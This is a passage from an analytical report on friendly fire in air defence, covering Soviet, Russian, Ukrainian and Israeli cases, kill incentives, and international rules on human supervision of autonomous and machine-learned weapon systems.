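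The officers on Sakhalin had reason to fear letting the plane go. On 4 April that year, US Navy fighters had flown over Zeleny, a small island in the Kurils that the Soviet Union controlled and Japan claimed. Lepingwell (*New Soviet Revelations About the KAL-007 Shootdown*, 1991) writes that air defence units then faced criticism for laxity and stayed on high alert through the summer. He relies mainly on interviews that the fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, gave to the Soviet newspaper Izvestia.

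Osipovich recalled the criticism more than seven years after the shootdown, but The Washington Post (1983) had referred to criticism of the Soviet air defence system's poor performance within three days. *In 1983, the Soviets Shot Down a Passenger Plane* (2026) also describes severe discipline for commanders who failed to intercept the American planes. Lepingwell mentions only criticism, so the severe discipline is less certain.

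Official sources confirm the background better than they confirm the reprimands. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, could not meet Osipovich for its 1993 investigation, but Russian representatives told it that the Izvestia articles were authentic. In those articles, he said 1983 was a difficult year for interceptor pilots in the region because US military aircraft had intruded so often.

Sayle puts more weight on two new laws, a border law of November 1982 and an air code of May 1983, which closed Soviet airspace to intruders and required air defence forces to use weapons if they could not stop a violation by other means. He reads them as leaving commanders no discretion, even over a lost airliner. That would correspond to the penalty for letting any intruder escape, under which a crew gains nothing by correctly identifying an aircraft as harmless.

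However, the officers behaved as if they had some discretion. In the Soviet recordings that Sayle quotes, General Kamenski, who commanded the region's air force, said of the target, "maybe it is some civilian craft or God knows who." General Kornukov, the sector commander, dismissed the idea because the aircraft had already flown over Kamchatka. But when he learned that the aircraft's navigation lights were on, he told Osipovich to force it to land instead of destroying it.

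Osipovich fired more than 200 warning rounds, but they were armour-piercing shells without tracer, so the airliner's crew probably could not see them. Kornukov then ordered him to destroy the target, and moments later complained that it was "already getting out into neutral waters" and demanded that the fighters hurry. The journalist Seymour Hersh, whom Lepingwell cites, argued that Soviet rules in 1983 required positive identification before an attack. If Hersh was right, the officers broke those rules, and the pressure to stop an intruder explains the attack better than the law does.

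The recordings fit the idea that commanders feared punishment for another escape. They also fit the simpler explanation that Kornukov believed he was chasing a spy plane and did not want to lose it. He does not refer to the April reprimands in the recordings that Sayle quotes. There is good evidence that Soviet officers were under pressure, but the effect of that pressure on this order is an inference.

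The later treatment of Soviet officers suggests that their superiors disliked a missed intruder more than a mistaken shootdown. Ivan Tretyak, who commanded the Far East military district and by Sayle's account gave the final order to fire in 1983, was put in charge of all Soviet air defence after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft in Red Square in 1987. Two radar officers reportedly received four and five years in a labour camp for letting the teenager through. These events came too late to influence anyone in 1983, but they would have taught later crews that a miss could be far worse for them than a false alarm.

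### The pilot's 200 roubles

In a New York Times interview carried by The Roanoke Times (1996), Osipovich said the authorities had paid him 200 roubles for shooting down the airliner, minus a small fee for postage. The officer who first detected it on radar received 400. Monthly pay was 230 roubles at the time, and Osipovich complained that people who took no part had received double that.

Osipovich is the only source for the bonus. The amount is plausible, since Sayle reports that the divers who recovered the wreckage got 200 to 250 roubles each. But the bonus could have influenced the shooting only if Osipovich expected it beforehand, and he does not claim that he did. If bystanders earned more than the pilot, it was hardly a payment for shooting the target down. He also told Izvestia that the promotion and medals he had been led to expect never came.

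His other statements are a reason for caution. According to Lepingwell, Osipovich told Izvestia that he had never identified the aircraft as an airliner and had apparently stayed at least two kilometres away. Within months he told South Korean television that he had known it was a commercial plane, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*. By 1996 he remembered flying 150 to 200 metres from it and seeing two rows of windows, but he still insisted that it was on a spy mission with no passengers.

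The different versions are compatible on one point. Osipovich told Izvestia that the aircraft did not look like any American military plane he knew, but he had not volunteered this to his controller. In 1996 he explained that nobody had asked. An order to stop intruders gives a pilot little reason to report evidence that an intruder might be harmless, and Kornukov had to decide without the best description available.

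### Stanislav Petrov's missing reward

Three weeks later, on 26 September 1983, another Soviet officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was on duty at the command centre of Oko, the satellite system for detecting nuclear missile launches. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* (2020) recounts that the system reported five launches from the United States. Petrov judged the warning to be a false alarm. An investigation found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds for a missile.

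Petrov told BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* 30 years later that he had thought the odds were 50-50 that the alarm was real, and that he relaxed only after 23 minutes, when no missiles had arrived. At even odds, holding back is the better choice under the formula whenever a false alarm would be worse than a miss. The comparison is loose because Petrov was reporting his judgement up the chain and could not launch anything himself, but a mistaken report could have contributed to a nuclear war.

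The Soviet military first praised Petrov and then interrogated him repeatedly, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University. He eventually received a reprimand, formally for errors in the logbook rather than for doubting the warning. He received no reward. Petrov said that honouring him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

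His case concerns the value of correctly holding fire, which the example also set at zero. If the crew in the example earned 20 each time it correctly held fire, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.4. The crew would then fire on about 7.5% of friendly aircraft instead of 9%, and on 71% of hostile ones instead of 74%.

Correct decisions to hold fire are hard to reward because they usually go unnoticed. A kill leaves wreckage or video, but when a crew rightly spares an airliner, it usually lands on time and nobody learns that it was nearly shot down. Petrov's decision was unusual because it was soon clear that he was right, when no missiles arrived. A military could still commend crews for well-documented decisions to hold fire, especially those that corrected a machine's mistake, if it was willing to publicise the mistake.

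Petrov attributed his decision partly to his civilian education. He was the only officer on his team who had one, and he believed that his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. His decision did not depend only on any rewards or penalties he expected.

### Russian fire groups and their own drones

In April 2026, reports appeared that Russian soldiers were shooting down Russian drones and claiming payment for them as Ukrainian ones. The soldiers belonged to mobile fire groups, small teams that move around and shoot at drones. If the reports are accurate, the soldiers made the kind of false claim described in the example, but there is little evidence for the payments.

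*Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* (2026), from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, is based on a Moscow Times report of 27 April, which relied on pro-war Russian Telegram channels. *Soldații ruși își doboară propriile drone și le prezintă comdandaților ca ucraiene*, from the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, draws on the same channels, so it does not independently corroborate the story.

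The story combines claims from two channels. One, whose name translates as "Drone Operator's Chronicle", complained that neighbouring units did not warn fire groups about their drone flights. It added that the groups could not always tell Russian drones from Ukrainian ones, so they fired at anything in the air. The second channel, Boevoy Rezerv ("Combat Reserve"), made the claim about rewards. Its evidence was a photograph of a Russian serviceman with a damaged Molniya, a Russian drone.

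A photograph like that cannot establish that the man shot the drone down, that he knew it was Russian, or that anyone paid him. According to UNITED24 Media, the channel claimed that groups presented drones as trophies to receive awards, but according to Digi24, it claimed that they were already receiving awards.

The story is more credible because pro-war channels have little reason to invent something that embarrasses their own side. But they also have complaints to press. Digi24 quotes another such channel that blamed poor coordination on the blocking of mobile internet and the slowing of Telegram, both of which also hurt the channels.

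Even if every detail is true, the reward may not have caused the shooting. Some commanders reportedly stuck Ukrainian symbols on the wreckage. They would have known by then that the drone was Russian, but may have mistaken it for a Ukrainian one when firing. They may have fired because they lacked flight information, then lied to collect the reward. Paying such claims is still a problem, because soldiers who learn that mistakes earn money have less reason to avoid them.

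Russian authorities offer money for shooting down drones, but the offers with clear terms were announced after the April reports and cannot have influenced what soldiers did that month. *Russia's Leningrad region introduces bounty for downed drones* (Poladova, 2026) describes a June offer to volunteers for mobile fire groups, with a salary of about 200,000 roubles a month and 100,000 roubles for each drone shot down. In September the defence ministry began forming interceptor units of reservists in the Moscow military district, with a salary of about $2,300 and a bonus for each drone, according to Nasha Niva's *Reservists in Moscow to be sent to drone destruction squads* (2026).

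The Russian army reportedly does check claims of successful attacks on Ukrainian troops. A Ukrainian military spokesman said in Ukrinform's *Russian military pay bonuses for FPV drone strikes on Ukrainian troops* that crews receive 25,000 roubles per successful strike, and only if a second drone has filmed the impact. This claim also needs caution, since he speaks for Russia's opponent. A fire group shooting at a drone in the dark would find it much harder to film a hit.

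### Four aircraft lost to Russian fire, or said to be

Russian air defences have also reportedly shot down crewed aircraft during the war. The strength of the evidence varies a great deal.

Russia's leadership has confirmed only the airliner's case. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, killing 38 people. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the plane while Russia was responding to Ukrainian drones.

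A Su-27 fighter crashed off Crimea on 28 March 2024. The Russian-installed governor of Sevastopol blamed a technical fault, while a Ukrainian spokesman called it friendly fire. The British Ministry of Defence, quoted in Ukrinform's *British intelligence comments on friendly fire incidents in Russian sky* (2024), saw only a "realistic possibility" that operators under growing pressure had shot at their own aircraft.

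Ukraine's Navy, citing intercepted radio messages, claimed that Russia shot down its own Su-30SM over Crimea in October 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russia Shot Down Its Own Fighter Jet Over Crimea During Drone Attack* notes that Russian officials had not commented and that pro-war channels said the cause was unknown. The crew ejected and survived.

The fourth aircraft was a light plane that crashed near Kolomna, not far from a missile factory outside Moscow. Two people died, including Pavel Koshkin, known for his posts about flying. Dagens, citing British newspapers, reports that damage to the wreckage suggested a missile, probably from a Tor system like the one that destroyed Flight 752 over Tehran. The authorities had not confirmed the cause. A fellow blogger said Koshkin always filed a flight plan and flew with his transponder on.

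These accounts describe operators who expected drones, worked under strain or did not know which aircraft were friendly. None shows that a reward influenced the crew. The announced bounties are also for groups that hunt drones, whereas larger missile systems would normally engage fighters and airliners. Together with the April reports, the four losses make a pattern of Russian friendly fire more plausible, but they add no evidence that money caused it.

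### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

Ukraine runs a much better documented reward scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints. It mostly rewards attacks on ground targets, so it is not a test of air defence. But it has a formal procedure for checking claims, which is important in the formula.

Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each vehicle or weapon they destroy. They exchange the points in an online government market for drones, electronic warfare equipment and ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* (2026) reports that units also earn points for reconnaissance, laying mines, delivering supplies and evacuation, and that orders take about ten days to arrive.

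To claim a strike, a unit must submit at least two videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Typically, the attacking drone films its approach until the picture cuts out, and a surveillance drone films the result. The military then confirms the strike in DELTA, its digital battlefield system. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,200 enemy personnel losses in April* (2026) reports 35,203 Russians killed or severely wounded that month, all verified by video.

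Two videos from separate drones are better evidence than a photograph of a soldier with a wreck, because the second drone's view makes it harder to invent a hit or claim the same target twice. But the videos are better evidence that a target was hit than that the decision to attack it was right. One submitted video shows a Russian soldier throwing his hands above his head and starting to run just before the drone reaches him, and another shows his body. Together they are good evidence that he was hit, but they may not show whether he was trying to surrender.

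The totals are also open to question. The Washington Post could not independently verify the videos it saw. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst at the Finnish Black Bird Group, notes that Ukraine's casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to fight. The ministry says it verified every strike, but a video can confirm a hit without showing how serious a wound is. The government also publicises the totals as a sign of success, which gives it some reason to be lenient when it checks claims.

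Another objection is that the scheme turns killing into a game. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency that devised it, says that units that destroy more receive more. This has some logic as a way to share out scarce drones, since they go to units that have shown they can use them. But it could also leave a competent unit in a quiet sector short of drones, or tempt a unit to chase valuable targets instead of the ones its commander needs hit.

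The choice of targets matters because the scheme seems intended to change behaviour. In autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier. An infantryman was worth 12 points, according to the defence minister, and a drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman. Hrytseniuk says the shift towards soldiers came after Russia had pulled back its vehicles and was sending in small groups on foot. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argues that killing infantry alone will not win the war. If he is right, better checks would not help, because even accurate scoring would reward too narrow an aim.

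The videos could be adapted to air defence, but they would not be enough at night or over a wide area. A better check would compare the time and place of each claimed kill with a record of the side's own flights. That would expose a false claim even if someone had stuck an enemy symbol on the wreck. But Russian fire groups reportedly lacked such a record, and a unit that had one before firing might not mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy one.

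### Status without money

Rewards other than money can lower the threshold for firing. The Royal Air Force's *From Spitfires to Sentry* compares some of its drone gunners in the Middle East to the "aces" of the Second World War, who had shot down at least five enemy aircraft. Several gunners shot down more than five targets in March 2026, some in a single night, and a few had finished training only months earlier. The RAF no longer formally awards the title of ace, so the reward is public praise.

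The RAF does not report that any of these gunners hit a friendly aircraft, and they were under attack, which gave them a stronger reason to fire than any title. Still, gunners judged by their kills get no credit for correctly holding fire, which they might do 50 times in a night. If status works like the reward in the formula, the RAF could reduce the risk by counting only kills it has checked against the records of friendly flights, and by praising good decisions to hold fire as publicly as it praises the aces.

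### High friendly fire without a reported bounty

Israel offers a useful comparison with Russia. In May 2024 Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, a US Marine Corps officer who works on air defence, said that 40% of the drones Israel had knocked down were its own. Trevithick (2024) reports the remark in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* and mentions no bounty. Pruden gave no dates or places, though he seemed to mean recent operations, especially in Gaza. The figure is second-hand, since Pruden does not serve in Israel's forces.

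Pruden's explanation was that soldiers at the front may have only seconds between seeing a small drone and being attacked by it, so they shoot if they cannot identify it at once. Small drones often cannot carry IFF equipment without losing flying time, and a unit that launches one may not tell anyone. "Drone Operator's Chronicle" described the same problems in Russia. These problems can evidently cause a great deal of friendly fire even when soldiers are not paid for each kill.

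The worked example gives a similar result. If soldiers fire at the unrewarded threshold of 2 and their own side flies five and a half drones for every hostile one, 40% of the drones they shoot down will be friendly. Adding the reward of 20, with half of false claims accepted, would raise that share to 47%. So would having their side fly about seven and a half drones for every hostile one, without any reward. A high share of friendly drones among those shot down is therefore poor evidence that soldiers are shooting for money.

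The comparison does not show that bounties are harmless either. Israel and Russia differ in their drones, their training and the attacks they face, and either army could have an unreported incentive. To measure the effect of a bounty, researchers would need to know how many friendly drones flew, how many were shot down by their own side, and when payments began. The reports of Russian soldiers claiming bounties for shooting down their own side's drones do not include this information. Researchers could compare the Leningrad region, which made its offer in June 2026, with a neighbouring region that paid nothing, if the number of Ukrainian attacks and the training of the fire groups were similar in both.

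## What rules on human supervision require, and what would make it work

A commander can change what a crew gains or loses by firing, but governments decide how much of the decision a person has to make. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. National rules, a voluntary declaration and a series of United Nations drafts call for human judgement but do not specify how much is enough.

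### What the texts ask of the person

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version of 25 January 2023 appears to be still in force. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for automatic mode, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It does require realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear feedback on the system's status.

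Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis fit that description, so the exemption covers the kind of weapon with the longest record of shooting down friendly aircraft.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It mentions automation bias by name and calls on states to reduce the risk by training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits. In Skitka's flight simulation, such training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so it is at best a partial remedy.

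The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December 2025, says states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The draft suggests no method, and all of it was provisional.

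Other clauses of the draft are more concrete. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also test the weapon in realistic simulations, give operators an interface they can understand, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair recounts in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and other states weakened it. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

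The clause on automation bias may still be in the text, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions. A delegation also praised the clause during the last week of talks, according to a United Nations transcript. The praise is weak evidence that the clause was kept, because the same delegation praised the provisions on reliability and predictability, which the group then cut.

The experts' definition probably covers existing air defence systems. On the day of adoption, the chair stated for the record that coverage depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. He added that a weapon is still covered if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the individual objects. A Patriot battery that can automatically engage whatever its software classes as a ballistic missile seems to meet both conditions, even when its crew approves each shot.

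Governments disagree about what the agreed words require. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not mean constant direct control. Russia said states should choose their own methods of control. A government that runs its batteries in automatic mode, with one poorly trained person at the console, could therefore claim to comply.

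The CCW Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with only a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026), and any one state can block a decision. Until at least 2028, crews will probably work under the general law of armed conflict and their own governments' orders.

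### Whether control has become nominal

Clearer wording in the rules would not help if operators cannot do what the rules require. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that this is already true of some air defence engagements. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four sets of failures: Iran Air Flight 655, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, the Patriot shootdowns, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

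Bode and Watts, like Hawley, start with the operator's move from controlling an engagement to watching one. The machine's work is too fast and too complicated for the operator to follow, yet the operator is supposed to catch its errors under pressure. In this role, which Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex", the operator can press a button but cannot deliberate about whether to press it.

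They also argue that governments have come to treat this reduced human role as acceptable without ever deciding that it is, because at least 89 militaries use air defence systems and few people object. Existing practice could then satisfy a future treaty that requires "human control". The American exemption for supervised defensive weapons and Türkiye's statement are both consistent with this argument, although neither proves that air defence led governments to accept the reduced role.

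Bode and Watts say that operators have real control only if they understand how the system makes its targeting decisions and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers ready in 2003 apparently did not realise that they would fire, so he did not meet the first condition. The new watch on the Gettysburg did not know that IFF was failing, so they could hardly have scrutinised a missing reply.

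The four cases support the argument unevenly. Aegis did not classify Flight 655 as hostile, and no computer is known to have done so for Flight 752. People made those identifications, so they cannot be explained by a machine that was too fast to supervise. Bode and Watts also chose only cases that ended in disaster, so their sample cannot show how often operators stopped a wrong shot. The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 fits their argument best, because the software supplied the false target and the crew had only seconds to act.

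The usual objection to requiring human judgement is that air defence is automated because people are too slow. A ship's radar might first detect a sea-skimming missile at about 27 km. At 3,000 km/h, the missile arrives in 32 seconds. To hit it 10 km out with an interceptor that flies a kilometre a second, the ship has to launch about ten seconds after detection. If ten such missiles arrived together, the operator would have one second to approve each launch. No training or display would make a considered decision possible in that time, and a rule that required one would mostly help the attacker.

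Automation can also prevent human errors. Flight 655 flew far too low and slowly to meet the Vincennes's automatic criteria for a hostile track, so a ship that fired only on that rule would have let it pass. In Tehran, a launcher that physically could not fire without a code from the coordination centre would not have shot down Flight 752. But both examples involve automation that restrains firing. A rule that strict would also have let many real attackers through, and the launcher would have been useless once its radio failed.

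The main disagreement is over whether decisions made before an attack count as human control. People choose the operating mode, the defended area and the criteria for identifying a missile, often months in advance and with plenty of time to think. Bode and Watts regard control at the moment of use as decisive. That seems too strict for a supersonic missile, because the earlier decisions are the only ones a person can make carefully. Their view is more convincing for an aircraft that takes seven minutes to arrive, because operators have time to check it, and a commander who set the rules months earlier cannot know that a particular jet's transponder has failed.

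### Approving shots and showing the evidence

If the operator is late, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that allows only a veto fires. Suppose an operator judges every track correctly but is too slow on one in five. The system proposes to engage 100 tracks, of which 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. With a veto, one friendly aircraft is lost. With approval, all five survive but 19 missiles get through. If the proportions are reversed, 19 friendly aircraft are lost with a veto, and one missile gets through with approval. Approval therefore suits situations when most tracks are friendly, and a veto suits a massed missile attack.

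One compromise is to require human approval to fire at aircraft but allow automatic fire at missiles. This would not protect an aircraft that the computer mistakes for a missile, as happened in both Patriot shootdowns. The system could therefore require approval whenever a track's classification has just changed, or its speed and height would also fit an aircraft. That would delay some engagements of real missiles by a few seconds. Approval alone would still not guarantee an aircraft's safety, as the case of the launchers on standby in 2003 showed.

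An operator's approval is a more useful check if the operator can see what the machine's identification is based on. A display can put the track's altitude history, speed and IFF replies beside the label, as the Navy's prototype did after the Vincennes disaster. The extra information takes time to read and makes the screen busier. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives some support for this approach.

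The same screen should also show how well the sensors are working. A ship could estimate this continuously by checking how many aircraft already known to be friendly, for example from the data link, are answering IFF. If 38 of 40 answer, silence from a new track is some evidence that it is hostile. If only 20 answer, half of all friendly aircraft appear silent, and the watch should stop treating silence as a sign of hostility. This would cost little beyond the software, but it fails when the data link is also down, as it was for part of the evening on the Gettysburg. Nobody has published a trial with missile crews, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on several accidents in which people relied on equipment they didn't know was faulty.

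### Limits, stop orders and training

Limits on a weapon's area of operation and target types work without any judgement by the operator. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. It reasons that such an object will probably still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes it, whereas a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

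Restricting the types of target a system may attack is sound for ground targets but helps less in air defence, where the difficulty is recognising the object. In 2003, Patriot was already firing automatically only at objects it classified as missiles. Limits on place, time and number are more robust because they apply even when the system misidentifies an object. A battery that cannot fire into an open airline corridor will not shoot down a misidentified airliner there, though an attacker who learns of the gap can fly through it. A cap of two automatic launches before someone must renew permission would limit the damage from a screen full of false tracks, but the battery might then fail to fire at a third real missile.

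A second officer needs different information from the first, as well as the authority to stop fire. The officer in the earlier example fires on 9% of friendly aircraft and 74% of hostile ones. If a second officer watches only the list of friendly flights, and stops 70% of the shots at friendly aircraft and 2% of the shots at hostile ones, the crew fires on 2.7% of friendly aircraft and still fires on 72.5% of hostile ones. Because the second officer uses a separate source, this gain does not depend on two people reading the same display differently.

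Every watch would need a trained person with no other duties, unlike the busy co-pilots in Skitka's experiment. The Gettysburg case shows why the authority to stop an engagement matters, since people who recognised the jets had no reliable way to stop the shooting. A stop order should take effect as soon as anyone on the watch gives it, and any disagreement should be settled afterwards. This will sometimes interrupt a justified engagement, so it suits targets that leave time to resume.

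Training that includes machine errors gives operators practice at doubting the system when they have good reason to, but it is hard to decide how often the simulator should be wrong. If the real system mislabels one track in 1,000, a trainee would need about 10,000 tracks to meet ten errors, which is more than any course can include. If the simulator mislabels one in 20, the trainee gets the practice but may leave expecting far too many errors and start to doubt correct warnings of real missiles. Instructors could teach the skill at the higher rate, tell trainees that this rate is artificial, and then finish with long sessions at the true rate. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but warn that it will not solve every problem, and Hawley agrees in his account of Patriot crews.

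Where a military rewards kills, it should also count wrongful ones against the unit. That may tempt units to hide errors, so the flight records that investigators check have to come from someone outside the unit. The December 2025 draft covers part of this by providing that states "must", not merely "should", have effective internal means of investigating and reporting incidents that may violate the law. No field evidence yet shows how counting wrongful shots would change what air defence crews do.

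### When the identifier is a learned model

Patriot's software in 2003 applied rules that engineers had written. When it misclassified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the RAF Board could identify the rule responsible and recommend narrowing it. A learned model's criteria are derived from examples and spread across thousands or millions of numerical settings. Engineers can retrain the model after an error, but they often cannot identify which part caused it or be sure that retraining has not introduced other errors.

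Such a model may be much better at telling aircraft apart, because it can combine many weak clues that no programmer would think to write down. Its mistakes can also be harder to spot. Suppose nearly all the friendly aircraft in the training data had working transponders. The model could learn to treat a missing reply as the sign of an enemy and score very well in tests. It would then fail on a friendly jet with a broken transponder, which is when the crew needs independent help. The screen might show "hostile, 97%", and the crew could not tell from that figure that it was the missing IFF reply counted a second time.

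Unfamiliar conditions are a problem for written rules too, as Patriot's false missile detections showed, but with a learned model it is harder to tell in advance which conditions are unfamiliar. A new type of drone, unusual weather or jamming can differ from anything in its training data, and the model can still report high confidence. An enemy can also look for such weaknesses, for instance by flying drones along the routes and at the speeds of light aircraft.

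Showing that a model has a very low error rate takes many trials. If it makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without an error. These results hold only for conditions like those tested, so desert heat, heavy jamming and crowded civil airspace each need their own trials, and retraining the model can invalidate the old results. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the UN experts that more complex systems could not be reliably tested by the methods in the draft. That may be too pessimistic for a model that only sorts missiles from aircraft, but it is more convincing for one that must recognise every kind of drone on a changing battlefield.

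The UN draft of December 2025 called for new legal reviews when changes significantly affect how a system identifies targets. It also called for a ban on systems that significantly alter their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. The final report dropped a clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability that the ICRC had called essential. This omission matters most for machine-learned models.

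The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite and drone images with other intelligence to help staff find and process possible targets. US forces reportedly used it in the 2026 war with Iran, but it does not control air defence, so its use in that war is no evidence that AI misidentified the American F-15Es over Kuwait.

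Supervision is easier in one respect when the target is a building, because staff may have hours to check it. But a large number of targets can reduce the time available for each. If ten people review 500 proposed targets in a 12-hour shift, each target gets about 14 minutes of one person's time. That is far more than a missile crew has, but it may not be enough to discover that a military building has become a school.

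American targeting doctrine may be moving towards a human veto. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that a revision approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", rather than people initiating them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes the future. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, but the report does not connect that strike with any AI system.

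### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

Governments agree that a machine cannot be held responsible. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain accountable for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Some governments think this still leaves a gap and that new rules are needed, because existing law places obligations only on states and people, according to the chair of the expert group, whom ThePrint quoted in March 2026. One delegation argued in the Geneva talks that human control has to stay in the text so that courts can determine who is responsible for a war crime (United Nations transcript).

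Operators who misidentify a target are hard to prosecute because of the state of mind that criminal law requires. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an operator who sincerely believes a "hostile" label has not chosen to attack an airliner, and a genuine mistake of fact will usually defeat the charge. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, for example when someone fires despite knowing that the system often errs. Under military discipline, a service can also punish negligence. A fair inquiry would consider what contrary evidence the operator had, how much time there was to use it, and what the service had taught crews to do. By those standards, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did little wrong, as the American investigators found.

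Commanders are harder to excuse when they knew about a fault and had time to act. An officer who keeps a ship on watch with failing IFF, without telling the crew or ordering another check, has made a deliberate decision with time to think that the operator did not have. The criminal doctrine of command responsibility fits such cases poorly because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and an honest mistake is not a crime. Commanders are therefore more likely to be reprimanded or relieved of command, though the public may not learn of it.

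Manufacturers and programmers are even less likely to be held liable in court. Families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. If a court ruled the same way on a machine-learning model, its developer would face little legal risk when the model misidentified a target. The contract would then have to hold the developer to account, by penalising undisclosed faults and requiring it to keep the data that investigators need.

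A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual committed a crime. Compensation helps the families but does not identify which officer, setting or supplier a navy needs to change. If governments want human supervision to come with responsibility, they could name in advance the person who approves each automatic mode, have that person accept its known faults in writing, and keep the recordings. After a shootdown, investigators could then establish whether the operator ignored good evidence or someone else's decisions had left the operator without any.
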